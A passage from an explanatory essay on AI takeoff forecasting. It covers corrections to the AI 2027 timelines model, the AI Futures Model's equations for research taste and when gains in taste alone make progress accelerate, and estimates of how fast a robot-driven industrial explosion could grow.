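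The model's most basic fault was that it didn't account for research getting harder. If AI doubled the speed of research, the model doubled the rate of software progress for as long as the multiplier stayed at 2. But a multiplier compares research with and without AI at the same moment, and faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Lifland gave an extreme example on AXRP of an AI that has a multiplier of a million when algorithms are almost as good as they can be. It would make little progress then, although it would transform research if brought back to the present. The takeoff forecast avoids this mistake because its human-only years start from the same point as the AI's work.

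Lifland corrected the fault in May 2025 after suggestions from a reader named Peter Johnson. The correction made the median date 13 months later in one version of the timelines model and eight months later in the other.

The second fault was a bug in the interpolation. Lifland and Jurkovic meant to interpolate the part of the multiplier above 1, which is the speedup that AI adds. The code interpolated the whole multiplier. With a starting value of 1.1 and a final value of 8.5, the multiplier halfway to the superhuman coder should have been

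1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^0.5 = 1.87

but the code calculated

1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^0.5 = 3.06

The bug brought the median date forward by about nine months. It would hardly matter in the takeoff forecast, where the multipliers are much larger. The two methods give multipliers of 10.8 and 11.2 halfway from 5 to 25.

A pseudonymous critic, titotal, had noticed a symptom of the bug. He ran the interpolation backwards and found that it implied a multiplier of about 0.6 in 2022, as if AI had been slowing research down. Jurkovic estimated that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster. The intended formula never gives a multiplier below 1. Titotal also found that without a speedup from AI, the median date in Lifland's preferred version was about four years later, so errors in the multiplier can change the forecast substantially. Lifland told AXRP that he had adjusted the model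 in response to some of titotal's points, but that the critique was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting.

The third fault was that the April version treated labour as the only input to software progress, leaving out experiment compute. The AI Futures Project later estimated that including compute moved the median about a year later. The takeoff forecast, by contrast, holds compute fixed through a year in which OpenBrain would be adding chips, so on that point its dates are, if anything, too late.

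## The AI Futures Model: taste as an explicit multiplier

For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how many times faster research would go at each milestone. Their next model, the AI Futures Model, calculates the speedup. The AI Futures Project published it on 31 December 2025, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead have since revised its settings. The model has separate equations for research taste, which rises as AI improves.

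The model is a loop. Coding labour and experiment compute determine experiment throughput. Throughput multiplied by the project's taste is research effort, which raises software efficiency. Better software raises effective compute, which improves AI's coding ability and taste.

| Quantity | Formula | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Coding labour, L | CES function over all coding tasks | ρ = −2 |
| Serial coding labour | L^λ | λ = 0.5 |
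| Experiment compute after diminishing returns | K^ζ | ζ = 0.65 |
| Experiment throughput, X | [α (K^ζ)^ρ + (1−α) (L^λ)^ρ]^(1/ρ) | ρ = −0.155 |
| Research effort | T × X | T depends on AI and human taste |
| Growth of software efficiency | dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X | β ≈ 0.315 |
| Effective compute, E | training compute × S | |

The defaults are Lifland's median settings from the December version. Each CES function has its own ρ, so the −2 for coding tasks is unrelated to the −0.155 for throughput.

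The model uses the same equations throughout, but coding drives most of the gains before the Automated Coder (AC) milestone, and taste drives most of them afterward. An AC is an AI that can replace the project's whole coding staff. An AI meets this standard if, with 5% of the project's compute and no human coders, it would be as productive as today's human coders are without AI. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose taste equals the top human researcher's.

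### From coding labour to experiments

The model treats coding as a continuous range of tasks. The share that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of effective compute rises. The curve levels off at 105% because one that levelled off at exactly 100% would always leave some coding tasks to people. METR finds the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary, and in its own simpler model AI approaches full automation without ever reaching it.

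Once AI can do a task, it keeps getting more productive at that task as effective compute grows. The model divides people and AI among the tasks to produce the most code. With ρ at −2, the tasks substitute for one another even less well than in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. Automating half of them multiplies coding labour by 2 to about 2.8, whereas in Davidson's model it multiplies research input by 2 to 8.

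The model then applies a severe penalty to coding labour for parallel work. With λ at 0.5, 100 times as much coding labour counts as only ten times as much serial labour, meaning work that speeds up a sequence of steps. Experiment compute has a milder penalty, so ten times as much compute counts as about 4.5 times as much.

The resulting throughput has a ceiling because labour and compute are slight complements. In the December version, the 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times, with a midpoint of about 20 on a logarithmic scale. If both inputs start at 1, a ceiling of 20 implies a weight on compute, α, of about 0.63. With that weight, cutting experiment compute to a tenth would leave throughput at 38% of its old level, close to the 40% that Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in *AI 2027*.

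METR prefers a Cobb-Douglas function, which has no ceiling. Lifland had rejected it because it implies that a project with unlimited compute and a fixed staff would progress infinitely fast. METR doesn't find this so implausible, because a lab with unlimited compute might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, and could then spend months developing algorithms that people using today's chips would need billions of years to find.

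METR also argues that the choice matters little, because the ratio of labour to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the period its model covers. That is right for the years before full automation. With α at 0.63, 100 times the coding labour raises throughput by a factor of 2.1 under the default and 2.4 under Cobb-Douglas. A million times the coding labour, which is more relevant to the later stages of takeoff, raises it by a factor of 6 under the default and 13 under Cobb-Douglas.

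The model also simplifies by having the project divide its compute among training, experiments and AI coders in fixed proportions. A real lab with more AI coders than it could use would presumably move some of the coders' chips to experiments. Halstead has explained that the best division is hard to define. A lab that wanted the most capable model by the end of the year would use all its compute for experiments until a certain date and then all of it for training, which isn't how labs behave.

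### How the model calculates taste

Human taste follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median researcher has a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, who stands for the top human, has a taste of 3.7. That percentile is 3.09 standard deviations above the median, so a researcher z standard deviations above the median has a taste of

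3.7^(z/3.09)

Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.53. A project with only human researchers has an average taste of 1.09, slightly above the median, because the best researchers raise the average.

AI taste is on the same scale. It starts from an estimate of the taste an AC would have, and then rises by a set number of standard deviations as the logarithm of effective compute rises. Because each standard deviation multiplies taste by a constant factor, AI taste is a power of effective compute:

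AI taste = (taste of an AC) × (E / E at AC)^m

In Lifland's median case for December, m is about 0.248, so a tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies AI taste by about 1.8. The model also has an upper limit on taste, which has little effect within the human range but slows further gains far above it.

AI then replaces every researcher whose taste it exceeds, and the project's taste is the mean across the remaining researchers and the AI replacements. The table uses this rule with the December value of 3.7.

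| AI taste, in standard deviations from the human median | AI taste multiplier | Researchers it surpasses | Project's taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.43 | 2% | 1.10 |
| −1 | 0.65 | 16% | 1.11 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.23 |
| 1 | 1.53 | 84% | 1.59 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 98% | 2.34 |
| 3.09 | 3.70 | 99.9% | 3.70 |

AI taste more than doubles between the first row and the third, but the project's taste rises by only 12%, because AI is replacing the people whose judgement contributed least. After AI passes the median, the project's taste rises faster, and near the top of the human range it nearly equals the AI's.

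### The unit of the slope

The number of standard deviations that AI gains is called the automated research taste slope. Lifland's value before August 2026 was 2.1. With m at 0.248, AI gains about 0.4 standard deviations per doubling of effective compute and 1.35 per tenfold increase, so the slope of 2.1 is not either of these rates.

A gain of 2.1 standard deviations would take a 36-fold increase in effective compute, or roughly a year of recent progress. Lifland has put the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5, released 29 months apart, at 10,000-fold, or about 45-fold a year. So the slope is most likely in standard deviations per year of progress at about the recent pace, not per calendar year. If AI progressed ten times faster, the same gain would take about five weeks.

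The difference between these readings is large enough to reverse the model's median result on whether gains in taste alone make progress accelerate. A slope of 2.1 per tenfold increase would raise m from 0.248 to 0.39, above the default β of 0.315.

### One project from before AC to SAR

This example assumes a project with fixed experiment compute, α at 0.63 and the other settings at their December defaults. It sets coding labour at AC to 32 times today's level, because the August version reaches AC at that coding speedup in its median case. It also gives the AC the taste of a median researcher, although with Kokotajlo's settings AI reached that level of taste slightly after AC, when serial coding labour was about ten times its starting value. The other figures for coding labour are illustrative.

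| Stage | Effective compute, relative to AC | Coding labour | Throughput | AI taste | Project's taste | AI R&D uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 1 | 1 | | 1.09 | 1 |
| Before AC | 1/30 | 4 | 1.3 | 0.43 | 1.10 | 1.3 |
| AC | 1 | 32 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.23 | 2.0 |
| Between AC and SAR | 5.5 | 100 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.59 | 3.1 |
| SAR | about 200 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.70 | 10 |

Before AC, nearly all the uplift comes from faster coding. AI can already do much of the programming, but it would improve on the judgement of only one researcher in 50.

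From AC to SAR, coding labour rises about 31-fold, but experiment throughput rises by only 63% because the project doesn't have enough compute to test all its code. Taste triples over the same period, so the project gets three times as much from each experiment. Because taste multiplies the whole output, the shortage of experiment compute doesn't reduce this gain.

The growing difficulty of research offsets most of this gain. Effective compute has to rise about 200-fold between the two milestones. If all of that came from software, the divisor S^β in the law of motion would rise 5.3-fold while research effort rose 4.9-fold, so software efficiency would grow at a slightly lower percentage rate at SAR than at AC. In the full model, the project also adds chips, which speeds up progress by raising experiment and training compute.

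The uplift of 10 at SAR is well below the 25 that *AI 2027* gave its superhuman AI researcher. Most of the difference could come from throughput. If unlimited coding labour raised throughput to its ceiling of 20, the same taste would produce an uplift of 68.

### The August 2026 revision

In August 2026, Lifland raised both of his taste settings after seeing results from a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. Halstead chose his own settings for the first time, partly based on the same results. Kokotajlo kept his slope, which was already higher than theirs. The last two columns of the table follow from these settings, assuming the slope is measured per year of progress.

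| Settings | Slope | Top-to-median multiplier | Yearly rise in AI taste | Years of progress from median to top human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 times | 1.5 |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 2.8 times | 1.3 |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 | 3.6 times | 1.1 |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | about 4 | 3.8 times | 1.0 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland agree on how much better the top researcher's taste is than the median researcher's, but they disagree about how fast AI improves from the median level to the top. The effect of this disagreement grows over time. Without the limit on taste, three years of progress would multiply AI taste by about 22 with Lifland's settings and by about 57 with Kokotajlo's.

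The two settings also interact. Raising the multiplier has an effect even if the slope stays the same, because it makes each standard deviation worth more. Lifland raised the slope by 10% and the multiplier by 8%, which together raised the exponent m by about 16%, if a year of progress still means the same increase in effective compute.

The August version also simulates the training of the leading model. In the December version, a better algorithm improved the project's AI as soon as researchers found it. In the August version, the project must first train a model with the new algorithm. An AI with excellent taste may find a way to make its successor even better, but the project can't use the successor's taste until training ends. This change makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

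The other large change is in how the model estimates the date of AC. The December version set the effective compute needed for AC by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete. METR objected that one setting, for whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, could move AC from 2028 to 2049. The August version can use trends in coding speedup or company revenue instead.

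In spring 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for AC had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months, and that Lifland's had shifted similarly. The August settings may not be the latest, because the project published another timelines update on 10 November 2026, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

### What the taste settings do to takeoff

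The slope is one of the settings that most affect the time from AC to superintelligence. The top-to-median multiplier and the taste of an AC also matter a good deal. So do the two settings behind throughput, the slowdown from losing 90% of experiment compute and the speedup from unlimited coding labour.

With Lifland's December settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from AC to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance in under three years. His own forecasts were higher, at 30% and 60%. He raised them mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also thought a project with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments, which the model doesn't allow for.

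Even so, the model's median takeoff is slower than the one in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the difference to how quickly AI taste improves. *AI 2027* made no explicit assumption about this, but its estimates of human-only years and its multipliers implied a rate. That rate was more optimistic than the slope the project later chose after looking at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other tasks.

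### Objections to the form of the equations

Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's simpler model, raised several doubts about the taste equations after discussing them with the modellers. He thought that averaging researchers' taste undervalues the best people. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile is one in a thousand, so she adds 0.0037 to the project's average taste. In a real lab, she may direct hundreds of others, who then run better experiments than they would have chosen themselves.

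The modellers accepted this. They had intended to replace the mean but ran out of time, and a more faithful version would have to track how much experiment compute each person and each AI controls. Replacing the mean could change the results substantially. If the staff's taste is already halfway between all-median and all-top, as *AI 2027* assumed for talent in general, the human project's taste starts at 1.9 instead of 1.09, and reaching SAR would multiply it by 1.9 instead of 3.4.

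Kwa also said he had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median, far above the human range, could find research ideas 50 times better. The model's later milestones depend on this. A superintelligent AI researcher, defined as in *AI 2027*, is a little over nine standard deviations above the median, which makes its taste 3.7 cubed, or about 51. With the August settings, the figure is 64 for Lifland and Kokotajlo and 82 for Halstead, again ignoring the limit.

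The reply was that the limit makes taste grow more slowly than exponentially at high levels, and that the exponential form is a good approximation near the human range. In a survey with 12 responses, the gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top was about the same as between the median and the top, with a ratio of 1.01 assuming 1,000 researchers and 0.95 assuming 100. This is some support for the curve among humans, but no respondent can have worked with a researcher nine standard deviations above the median. At that level, the result depends on where the modellers set the limit.

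The choice of scale matters as much. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives an example in which six more orders of magnitude of effective compute put AI six orders of magnitude above the best human in rank order. If the best human is one in a thousand, such an AI is one in a billion, or about six standard deviations above the median. On the AI Futures Model's scale, that is a taste of about 13. If AI instead gained 1.35 standard deviations per order of magnitude, as in Lifland's median case for December, its taste would be about 110 before any limit. Redwood Research considers rank order too cautious at and beyond the top of the human range and prefers standard deviations, as the AI Futures Project does.

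Kwa also had doubts about the throughput formula, whose parameters the modellers estimated by imagining human researchers with ten times the compute or unlimited coding help. But a superhuman researcher might learn to run each experiment with less compute, or coordinate so well that the penalties for parallel work shrink. Kwa wasn't sure whether these gains differ from an increase in taste.

Savings in compute and gains in taste enter the equations differently. A saving in compute has to pass through ζ and the CES function, while taste multiplies research effort directly. For the example project at SAR, needing only a tenth of the compute per experiment would roughly triple throughput, but ten times the taste would multiply research effort by ten. The modellers agreed that AI and human labour should ideally have different parallel penalties, but the December version applies the same ones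 to both.

They also acknowledge that the model leaves out ways human and AI taste may complement each other. In the model, AI either replaces a researcher or leaves her judgement as it was. So a weak AI can't help a strong researcher by spotting a flaw in her experiment, and a researcher who is good at choosing problems gains nothing from an AI that is good at designing tests. This probably makes the model too pessimistic about the period before AC, when AI taste is below that of most researchers and so has almost no effect on the modelled project.

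*Research is exploration*, a comment on the model, disputes that taste is a general skill. Like *You can't skip exploration*, it describes taste as something researchers build by running experiments and lose as their field changes. If this is right, a modeller would want to know how quickly taste goes out of date.

The AI Futures Model captures part of this indirectly. Software efficiency rises only through research effort, which requires experiments, and AI taste rises with effective compute, so a project that runs more experiments acquires better taste sooner. But a project could also raise effective compute by buying chips for a larger training run, and in the model its taste would improve without any new experiments. Taste also never declines in the model. An AI that matches the top human researcher keeps a taste of 3.7 even after its discoveries have changed the field, and human researchers'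 taste stays at its original level no matter how many experiments AI coders let them run. If taste does lose value as the field changes, the slope should be lower when the field is changing quickly, as one would expect during a takeoff.

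## When gains in taste alone make progress accelerate

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), better AI taste speeds research up and the growing difficulty of research slows it down. Once AI does all the research, more coding labour adds little because experiment compute is scarce. On a fixed stock of chips, the pace then depends mainly on whether taste improves faster than research gets harder. If it does, the *AI Futures Model* calls this a taste-only singularity, in which each doubling of AI R&D uplift after full automation takes less time than the one before, with no extra coding labour or compute.

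### The condition m > β

Suppose AI does all the research, while coding labour, experiment compute and training compute stay fixed. Experiment throughput, X, is then constant. AI taste, T, is a power of effective compute with exponent m, and with training compute fixed, effective compute rises only when software efficiency, S, rises. T is therefore proportional to S^m, and the law of motion becomes

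growth rate of S = T × X ÷ S^β = constant × S^(m−β)

The exponent m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If m is larger than β, the growth rate of S rises as S rises. If m is smaller than β, software keeps improving, but at a falling percentage rate.

With Lifland's median settings from December 2025, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315. When S doubles, taste rises by 19%, but a given percentage gain in S takes 24% more research effort. Software efficiency therefore grows about 5% more slowly after the doubling.

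The condition resembles the one in the first section, where AI researchers became more numerous but no smarter, and progress accelerated if λ exceeded β. Here, extra researchers make no difference, and m replaces λ.

### How long each doubling takes

With throughput fixed, uplift is proportional to taste, so uplift doubles when S rises by a factor of 2^(1/m). In Lifland's median case, that is about four doublings of software efficiency, or a 16-fold rise.

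After uplift has doubled, research goes twice as fast, which by itself would halve the time to the next doubling. But S is now 2^(1/m) times higher, so research has become harder by a factor of 2^(β/m). The ratio of each doubling time to the previous one, which the AI Futures Project calls b, is therefore

b = ½ × 2^(β/m) = 2^(β/m − 1)

If m equals β, b is 1 and every doubling takes equally long. In Lifland's median case, research becomes 2.4 times harder each time its speed doubles, so b is about 1.2 and each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling took a year, the second would take about 14 months and the fifth about two years.

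If b stays below 1, the doubling times shrink geometrically and add up to a finite total, the first doubling time divided by 1 − b. With a b of 0.7 and a first doubling of one year, infinitely many doublings would fit into three years and four months. The "singularity" in the name refers to this property of the equation, but in the full model the limit on taste prevents it from happening. Even without that limit, b can't fall below 0.5, because β is positive in the model. Each doubling of research speed therefore takes at least half as long as the one before, however fast taste improves.

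*AI 2027* has a similar ratio, although it estimates human-only years and progress multipliers instead of taste. If each doubling of cumulative research doubles uplift r times, then b = 2^(1/r − 1). The last two steps of the takeoff forecast correspond to r of about 2.8 and 1.6, giving b values of 0.64 and 0.78. The AI Futures Project summarises this as a b of roughly 0.7.

### The December results

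The new model is less aggressive than *AI 2027*. In Lifland's median case there is no taste-only singularity, because each doubling of uplift takes 20% longer than the last. But the uncertainty is large. In simulations with his settings, b is below 1 in 38% of runs and below 0.7 in 17%, which makes those 17% at least as aggressive as *AI 2027*.

Simulations that reach a superhuman coder early are more aggressive. Among those that do so in 2027, 35% have a b below *AI 2027*'s, about twice the overall share. The AI Futures Project attributes this to settings that make automation more powerful both before and after that milestone, and to the modellers' assumption that AI whose coding improves quickly tends to improve quickly in taste.

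Kokotajlo isn't sure that this link between early arrival and fast takeoff holds. If AI research is automated later, companies will have far more compute by then. He also expects the first methods that work to use compute inefficiently, which would leave a lot of room for improvement, so a late takeoff could be extremely fast.

A b above 1 doesn't rule out a fast takeoff either, because b describes a project with fixed compute. In the full model, the project keeps adding chips and coding automation still helps a little. The model's probability of getting from a superhuman coder to superintelligence at least as fast as in *AI 2027*'s median forecast is 38%. The share of simulations with b below 1 is also 38%, but these need not be the same simulations as the fast ones.

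The growth in compute also makes very slow takeoffs less likely. *AI 2027*'s takeoff model held compute fixed, so progress could stall for decades in simulations where research got harder too quickly. In the newer model, additional chips eventually speed progress up again.

### From the Automated Coder to superintelligence

With Lifland's December settings, the median simulation takes about five years to get from AC to superintelligence. After adjusting for effects that the model leaves out, his own median forecast was two years and Kokotajlo's was one and a half.

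Growth in compute has a large effect when m is only slightly below β. If training compute grows by c doublings a year and throughput stays fixed, the growth of software efficiency tends towards a steady rate:

growth of S = m × c ÷ (β − m)

With Lifland's medians, that is 3.7 doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of training compute. A bigger training run improves taste, better taste improves software, and better software improves taste again. The loop would die out without new chips, but it amplifies any growth in chips. METR projects that compute will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029. If training compute kept up that pace, the growth of software efficiency would approach about five doublings a year, compared with the 2.3 that METR uses for January 2026. Getting close to that rate would take years, though, and growth in compute probably won't last that long.

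This helps explain an odd result in the online model. A user noticed that changing how quickly METR's time horizon accelerates, which is a setting for the date of AC, lengthened the time from AC to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four. A member of the team then changed a different setting to delay AC to about the same date, and takeoff again took four years and two months. The most likely reason is that compute grows more slowly by 2040, so a takeoff that starts then gets less help from new chips.

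The time from AC to superintelligence is most sensitive to the taste slope, which makes sense because m is proportional to it. The slope affects both how far software has to improve for each doubling of uplift and whether the doublings get faster.

The other taste and throughput settings named in the previous section can each lengthen the period beyond six and a half years. So can the growth rate of software efficiency in 2024, which sets the scale for all later progress, and the distance beyond SAR that an AI must go before it matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That distance is partly a guess about how skill at AI research carries over to other work, and the modellers describe their conversion between the two as very rough. An error in that conversion would change the forecast date of superintelligence but not the speed of AI research.

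Fast progress is also possible in a model that leaves out research taste. In METR's simpler model, software efficiency can't grow faster than exponentially unless its inputs do, so a taste-only singularity is impossible. Research output still rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035, through growth in compute and the automation of existing tasks. Kwa concludes that if existing trends continued, AI would probably become extremely powerful even without superhuman research taste, only somewhat later than in the AI Futures Model's fast scenarios.

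### What the August settings imply

The modellers' August 2026 settings raise m. Because m is proportional to the slope multiplied by the natural logarithm of the top-to-median multiplier, anyone can estimate the new b from the old one. A b of 1.2 means that β/m was 1.26. With Lifland's new slope and multiplier, m rises by a factor of

(2.3 × ln 4) ÷ (2.1 × ln 3.7) = 1.16

If β hasn't changed, β/m falls to 1.09 and b falls to 1.06. The table gives the same calculation for the other two modellers. The calculation is simple arithmetic on the modellers' median settings, not output from the model, and it leaves out the limit on taste and the time needed to retrain AI. It also assumes that a year of progress still means the same increase in effective compute.

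| Settings | m | b if β = 0.315 | b if β = 0.5 | Time for a 16-fold gain in taste if β = 0.315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December | 0.25 | 1.20 | 2.01 | 1 |
| Lifland, August | 0.29 | 1.06 | 1.66 | 0.66 |
| Halstead, August | 0.36 | 0.92 | 1.31 | 0.40 |
| Kokotajlo, August | 0.38 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 0.36 |

The last column gives times relative to Lifland's December settings, with the same initial software growth rate. A 16-fold gain takes AI from the top human researcher's taste to that of a superintelligent AI researcher if the multiplier is 4.

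So Halstead's and Kokotajlo's median settings imply a taste-only singularity, while Lifland's fall just short. Kokotajlo's settings probably implied one before August too, since his slope was already 3.

Lifland's and Halstead's settings lie on opposite sides of b = 1, the threshold for an explosion, but times don't change abruptly there over the four doublings in the last column. They fall steadily as m rises, including between Lifland's two settings, which are both above the threshold. With Kokotajlo's settings, the first doubling takes only a little over half as long as with Lifland's December settings, because it requires 2.6 doublings of software efficiency instead of four. The saving grows with each later doubling. The threshold would matter more over dozens of doublings, but the limit on taste would probably take effect long before then.

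β matters as much as m does, and the evidence about it is no better. The AI Futures Project calls its own estimate of how quickly software research gets harder "fairly aggressive". At a β of 0.5, none of the settings in the table gives a taste-only singularity. METR's range runs from 0.3 to 1, so Lifland's December value of m is below all of it and Kokotajlo's is above only the bottom ninth or so. Someone who accepts all of Kokotajlo's views on taste can still reject his conclusion by holding a different view of how fast ideas run out.

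### Why waiting for retraining matters

The formula for b assumes that a better algorithm improves AI taste at once, without the retraining that the August version of the model requires. Until a training run ends, the researchers are copies of the old AI, with its taste, and they work on problems that keep getting harder.

A training run of a few months is a minor delay if uplift takes years to double, but the delay doesn't shrink as progress accelerates. If the first doubling takes 12 months and b is 0.7, the fifth would take less than three months and the sixth about two. A project whose training runs take three months can't keep to that schedule, because the AI needed for the sixth doubling would still be in training.

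The next table shows the size of this effect in a simple calculation with fixed compute and b set to 0.7. Each training run takes three months, starts as soon as the previous one ends, and uses the best algorithms available on its first day.

| First doubling of taste without retraining | 16-fold gain, no retraining | 16-fold gain, three-month training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 30 months | 45 months |
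| 3 months | 8 months | 18 months |

Retraining lengthens the slower takeoff by half and more than doubles the length of the faster one, so the August change mainly reduces the chance of very fast takeoffs. Retraining also removes the singularity in the strict sense. AI taste stays constant during each training run and software improves by a finite amount, so infinitely many doublings would require infinitely many runs.

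A project could recover some of the lost speed by shortening its training runs. At an m of 0.25, halving the training time on the same chips would lower the new AI's taste by about 16%, but better algorithms would come into use twice as often. Some improvements, such as better tools for an existing AI, may need no new run, which would also recover some speed.

The December model may have left out other delays besides retraining. In his August forecasts, Halstead allowed for unknown steps that have to happen one after another. With 25% probability, he set a minimum of six months on the time from AC to AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Because the model also ignores AI's effect on chip design and production, he capped the same period at two, five or ten years or left it uncapped, with equal probability for each.

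### Taste as a stock of experience

All of these calculations assume that AI taste follows effective compute. The comment *Research is exploration* and the essay *You can't skip exploration* give reasons to doubt this. Both treat taste as a stock of experience, which the essay calls "a kind of capital", that loses value as a field changes.

Some of what looks like taste carries over between fields. The essay distinguishes general habits of good exploration, such as open-mindedness and planning for informative results, from the experience needed to recognise what is new or interesting in a particular field. An expert who moves to another field usually contributes only after becoming familiar with it. More effective compute could plausibly improve the general habits straight away, but the field-specific part would still need another source.

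The essay's writer has argued elsewhere that to choose better experiments, AI must observe far more of them, learn more from each one than people do, or reason enough to make up for weak taste. He expects the returns to extra reasoning to diminish sharply until new results come in. AI could also absorb what human researchers already know from textbooks, lab notes and interviews, but that would be a one-time gain that lost value as the field moved on.

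The view is easy to put into an equation. Let A be the stock of taste, X the number of experiments a year and a the taste that AI gains from each. Then

dA/dt = a × X − δ × (growth rate of S) × A

The parameter δ (delta) is the rate at which existing taste goes out of date. If δ is 1, doubling software efficiency halves the value of what AI had learned before.

Suppose a and X are constant, and A replaces T in the law of motion. Experiments then add the same amount of taste every year, however good the AI already is, so the percentage gain keeps shrinking. Faster progress also makes old taste go out of date faster. As a result, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(−β/2), which falls as S rises for any positive β, so gains in taste still help but can never make progress accelerate on their own.

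Progress accelerates only if AI learns more from each experiment as software improves. If a rises in proportion to S^n, the growth rate of S becomes proportional to S^((n−β)/2), so progress accelerates when n > β. This condition has the same form as m > β, but n measures how fast AI gets better at learning from experiments, and the exponent is half as large. With n equal to Kokotajlo's m of 0.38, b would be 0.94 instead of 0.89.

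In this version, the loss of old taste delays a singularity but doesn't prevent it. δ lowers AI's taste at any given level of software, but it doesn't appear in the condition for a singularity. With the same n and a δ of 1, taste would be about half as high as if nothing went out of date, and software would improve half as fast.

Estimates of β, which measures how quickly software research gets harder, may already include some of this loss, because human researchers' intuitions also went out of date during the years the estimates cover. But those researchers had years to relearn. If a takeoff fits a decade of such change into one year, AI has to replace its taste ten times faster, and its supply of experiments probably hasn't grown tenfold.

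AI would have advantages in building up the stock. According to *You can't skip exploration*, an AI research staff could pool its experience, be much larger than a human staff, see far more experiments than any person does in a career, and think much longer about each result. These advantages raise *a*, possibly by a lot. A one-time rise in *a* speeds up research, but only a continuing rise produces a singularity.

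Trends in effective compute are a poor guide to whether learning from experiments keeps improving. According to the essay, the basic training methods behind current AI seem to need far more data than people do to learn the same thing, although this may be changing as models grow. The essay also predicts that research on learning from less data will have different returns from research on effective compute, partly because gains in effective compute are easier to verify. If so, *S* could rise quickly while *a* barely changed, and an AI with 100 times the effective compute might not develop taste much faster in a field that had just changed.

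## The industrial explosion: learning more from each robot built

As a company makes more of a product, it usually learns to make it more cheaply, and economists have measured this effect in many industries. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, uses those measurements to estimate how fast production could grow if robot factories built more robots and more robot factories.

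In this model, the closest thing to progress per experiment is how much the builders learn from each robot. Hadshar and Davidson assume plentiful AI labour as good as the best humans but no better, so they leave open how much more a superintelligence would learn. One of them debated this question with a commenter when the article appeared on the forum LessWrong in June 2025.

### From directed workers to nanotechnology

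Hadshar and Davidson divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch what they do, advise them in real time and coordinate large projects. This could raise physical output about tenfold. Better workers would contribute a factor of 2, better-run firms a factor of 3, and office workers moving into manual jobs another factor of 2.

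The factor for better workers comes from studies finding that the best worker in a firm produces 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* passed on David Manheim's objection that the factor assumes a normal distribution of ability. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, AI direction could achieve more.

In the next stage, robots replace the human workers. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make other machines, and the network as a whole could reproduce without any single robot having to copy itself. The final stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger structures. Small things can copy themselves faster, as bacteria do.

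Hadshar and Davidson expect an industrial explosion to start later than an intelligence explosion and go more slowly at first. Data on physical work is expensive to collect. Building millions of robots would also take years, whereas a company can run millions of copies of an AI as soon as it has trained one.

### How long the first doubling would take

The most recent doubling in the number of robots worldwide took six years. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that, with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour, a self-reproducing robot industry would double in about one year.

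They get this figure in two ways. One is to compare what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers added about $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of physical capital they used. If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, the capital stock would double in about two years. Human labour costs make this estimate too optimistic, but robots could work through the night, which should more than compensate. Better management by AI might then shorten the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4.

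The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But that price is based on the manufacturer using a factory that will last for years. Doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building new factories within weeks, at a much higher cost. Allowing for this raises the estimate to one to two years, though cheap AI labour might halve that. Hadshar and Davidson put less weight on this method.

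The appendix ends with a more cautious figure of "a few years". The estimate also assumes that the robot industry reinvests everything it produces. In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, one of its authors pointed out that people today consume about 80% of output and reinvest 20%. If that continued, each doubling would take five times as long.

Several commenters thought a year was too short. A factory that runs on solar power has to make panels for its successor, and today's panels take one to four years to generate the energy used to make them. Another commenter objected that energy and raw materials would become very expensive once robot factories needed large amounts of them. An author replied that the factory calculation already covers resources, because some of the value could come from mining. The commenter answered that a new mine takes more than a decade to explore and assess,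 then over four years to plan and build. The factory figures also cover only manufacturing, and mining usually needs more capital per dollar of output.

Input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, are better suited to this problem. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a July 2026 podcast episode, Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving used them to estimate how fast the economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. He also found a doubling time of roughly a year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. The person who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum thought his analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but provided very little information about how likely it was.

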